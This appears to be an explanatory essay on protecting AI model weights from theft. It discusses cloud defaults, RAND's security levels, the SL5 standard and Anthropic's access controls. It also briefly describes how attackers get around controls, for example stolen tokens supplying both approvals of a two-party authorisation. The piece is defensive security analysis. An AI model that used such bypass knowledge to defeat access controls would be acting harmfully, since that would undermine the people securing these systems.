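Frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, are a minority of the organisations that hold weights. The rest include start-ups, universities, and banks or hospitals with their own fine-tuned models. Some have a security team, while others have a single engineer who set up the cloud storage years ago. Snowflake's customers are similarly varied, and with such a mix the platform's settings probably matter more than any one customer's diligence.

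RAND says that organisations gain a variety of protections just by using modern cloud platforms. It recommends that those investing little in security rely on existing products, since home-made ones are more likely to introduce new weaknesses.

Model-hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers store and share models, are in an even better position to set defaults because they know which files are weights, which a general cloud provider may not. They can keep unpublished models private and require MFA from everyone who can download them, without imposing the same rules on other data.

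Many fine-tuned models start from weights that anyone can download, but the fine-tuning may be private and worth protecting. A criminal with a bank's fraud-detection model, for example, could test transactions against it until one got through. RAND excludes published models from its analysis because there is no value in securing particular copies, but that reason doesn't apply to a model with private fine-tuning.

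Since programs do most of the reading, cloud providers would have to extend their defaults from people's logins to programs' keys. Three changes look feasible:

- **Disabling leaked keys.** Snowflake already does this with passwords, even at the risk of breaking a program. Once CloudSEK and Hudson Rock had the stolen data, cloud providers could have checked the keys in it and disabled any that worked.
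- **Expiry dates.** If new keys lasted 90 days unless the customer chose otherwise, every such key stolen on 24 March would have stopped working by 22 June, well before the August reports.
- **Limits on where temporary credentials work.** A cloud provider knows which machine it gave a temporary credential to. Without asking the customer for a list of allowed addresses, it could therefore refuse that credential by default when it arrives from outside the customer's network.

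The third change would force a thief to copy the weights from the machine itself, where the developer has a better chance of noticing 2 terabytes leaving. It would not stop malware from copying them there.

### Why a frontier lab needs more than defaults

A frontier lab is a single customer whose model weights governments may want to steal. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. Compromised credentials are only one category, and others include bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before it arrives, and breaking into the building. RAND warns that strong protection against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another.

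RAND then defines five security levels, each of which includes all the measures below it.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | MFA, SSO, basic limits on access |
| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | Hardware security keys for sensitive actions, weights kept only on servers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through restricted software, approval by more than one person |
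| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect weights while the model runs |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

Snowflake spent more than two years making MFA mandatory, but RAND places MFA in level 1, which it considers insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. RAND is describing attackers who try something else when a password fails. MFA would probably have stopped most of the 2024 thefts, because those thieves could choose among many accounts and had little need to try another method.

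A general cloud provider could impose parts of level 2, such as hardware keys for administrators. From level 3 up, it would need to know which people and programs should be able to use the weights, and only the lab knows that. Many of the provider's other customers would also leave if it limited how fast they could move their data.

Security at the top level is even further from anything a platform could switch on. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a first version of what it might require in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. Their design has no connection to outside networks and keeps weights in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where only signed and tested code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other measure fails.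 Because of this limit, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and they focus on buildings and hardware because those take years to prepare. They admit that the limit on outgoing data might prevent labs from training one model across several sites. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but that does not commit either company to the standard.

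Experts disagree about how much of this is necessary. Some experts RAND consulted thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They agreed much more about levels 1 and 2, which cover most of the feasible cloud defaults.

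The gap between the threats frontier labs face and those other companies face may shrink. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If he is right, a start-up may eventually face attacks that only a government could carry out today, and defaults designed to stop attackers with old stolen passwords will protect it less.

Ordinary default settings are still useful to a frontier lab because they cover the accounts that nobody remembers to check. A lab can protect its main copy of the weights extremely well and forget another one. RAND lists less secure copies among the ways around a security system, and Snowflake's unprotected demo account was a milder case of the same problem.

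Labs also have secrets other than weights, and cloud settings can do little to protect some of them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a valuable training technique may be spread across code, messages and people's memories, and that some techniques can be passed on in a brief conversation.

### What Anthropic has promised

No cloud provider imposes the higher levels, so adopting them is up to the labs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its plans and revised them several times.

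In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan for controlling access to its model weights, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent, highly privileged access. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and respond to a prompt on a hardware device. Researchers' tools would work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It called these descriptions non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

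In a May 2025 report, Anthropic listed two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing bandwidth among the measures protecting its model weights. These measures were part of Anthropic's own ASL-3 standard and were meant to stop non-state attackers. That same month, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic was candid about this exclusion, but insiders are one of the main threats at RAND's level 3.

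Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old version committed it to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 measures continue, but RAND's level 4 is among the recommendations for the whole industry.

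The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps this structure. Anthropic sets out its own security goals separately in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* and removes some details from the public copy so as not to help attackers. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the goals hard for outsiders to check. thezvi also complains that they are only "public goals", not commitments.

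Anthropic's argument about competitors suggests that diligence alone may not be enough. Snowflake could set one rule for all its customers, so accepting it put none of them at a disadvantage to a rival. Cloud providers cannot do the same for frontier labs at levels 4 and 5. A government could, or the labs could agree on a common standard, but a voluntary standard would have the same weakness as the Secure by Design pledge unless somebody checked compliance.

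The October attack on LiteLLM also shows a weakness in two-party authorisation. Two approvals protect weights only if two people give them, and the attacker used stolen tokens to supply both approvals. Anthropic's plan to require a prompt on a hardware device handles this better, as long as the system requires the prompt at every access and nobody can turn the requirement off unnoticed.

Limits on outgoing bandwidth slow a theft whichever credential the thief has stolen. If a lab allowed only 10 megabits per second to leave the machines that hold its weights, copying the 2-terabyte model would take about 18 and a half days instead of 27 minutes. That speed is only an illustration, and a busy public service might need a higher one. A lab can consider such a limit because its models' answers are tiny compared with the weights. A cloud provider could hardly make it the default for everyone,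 because some companies move terabytes of sales records or video every night.
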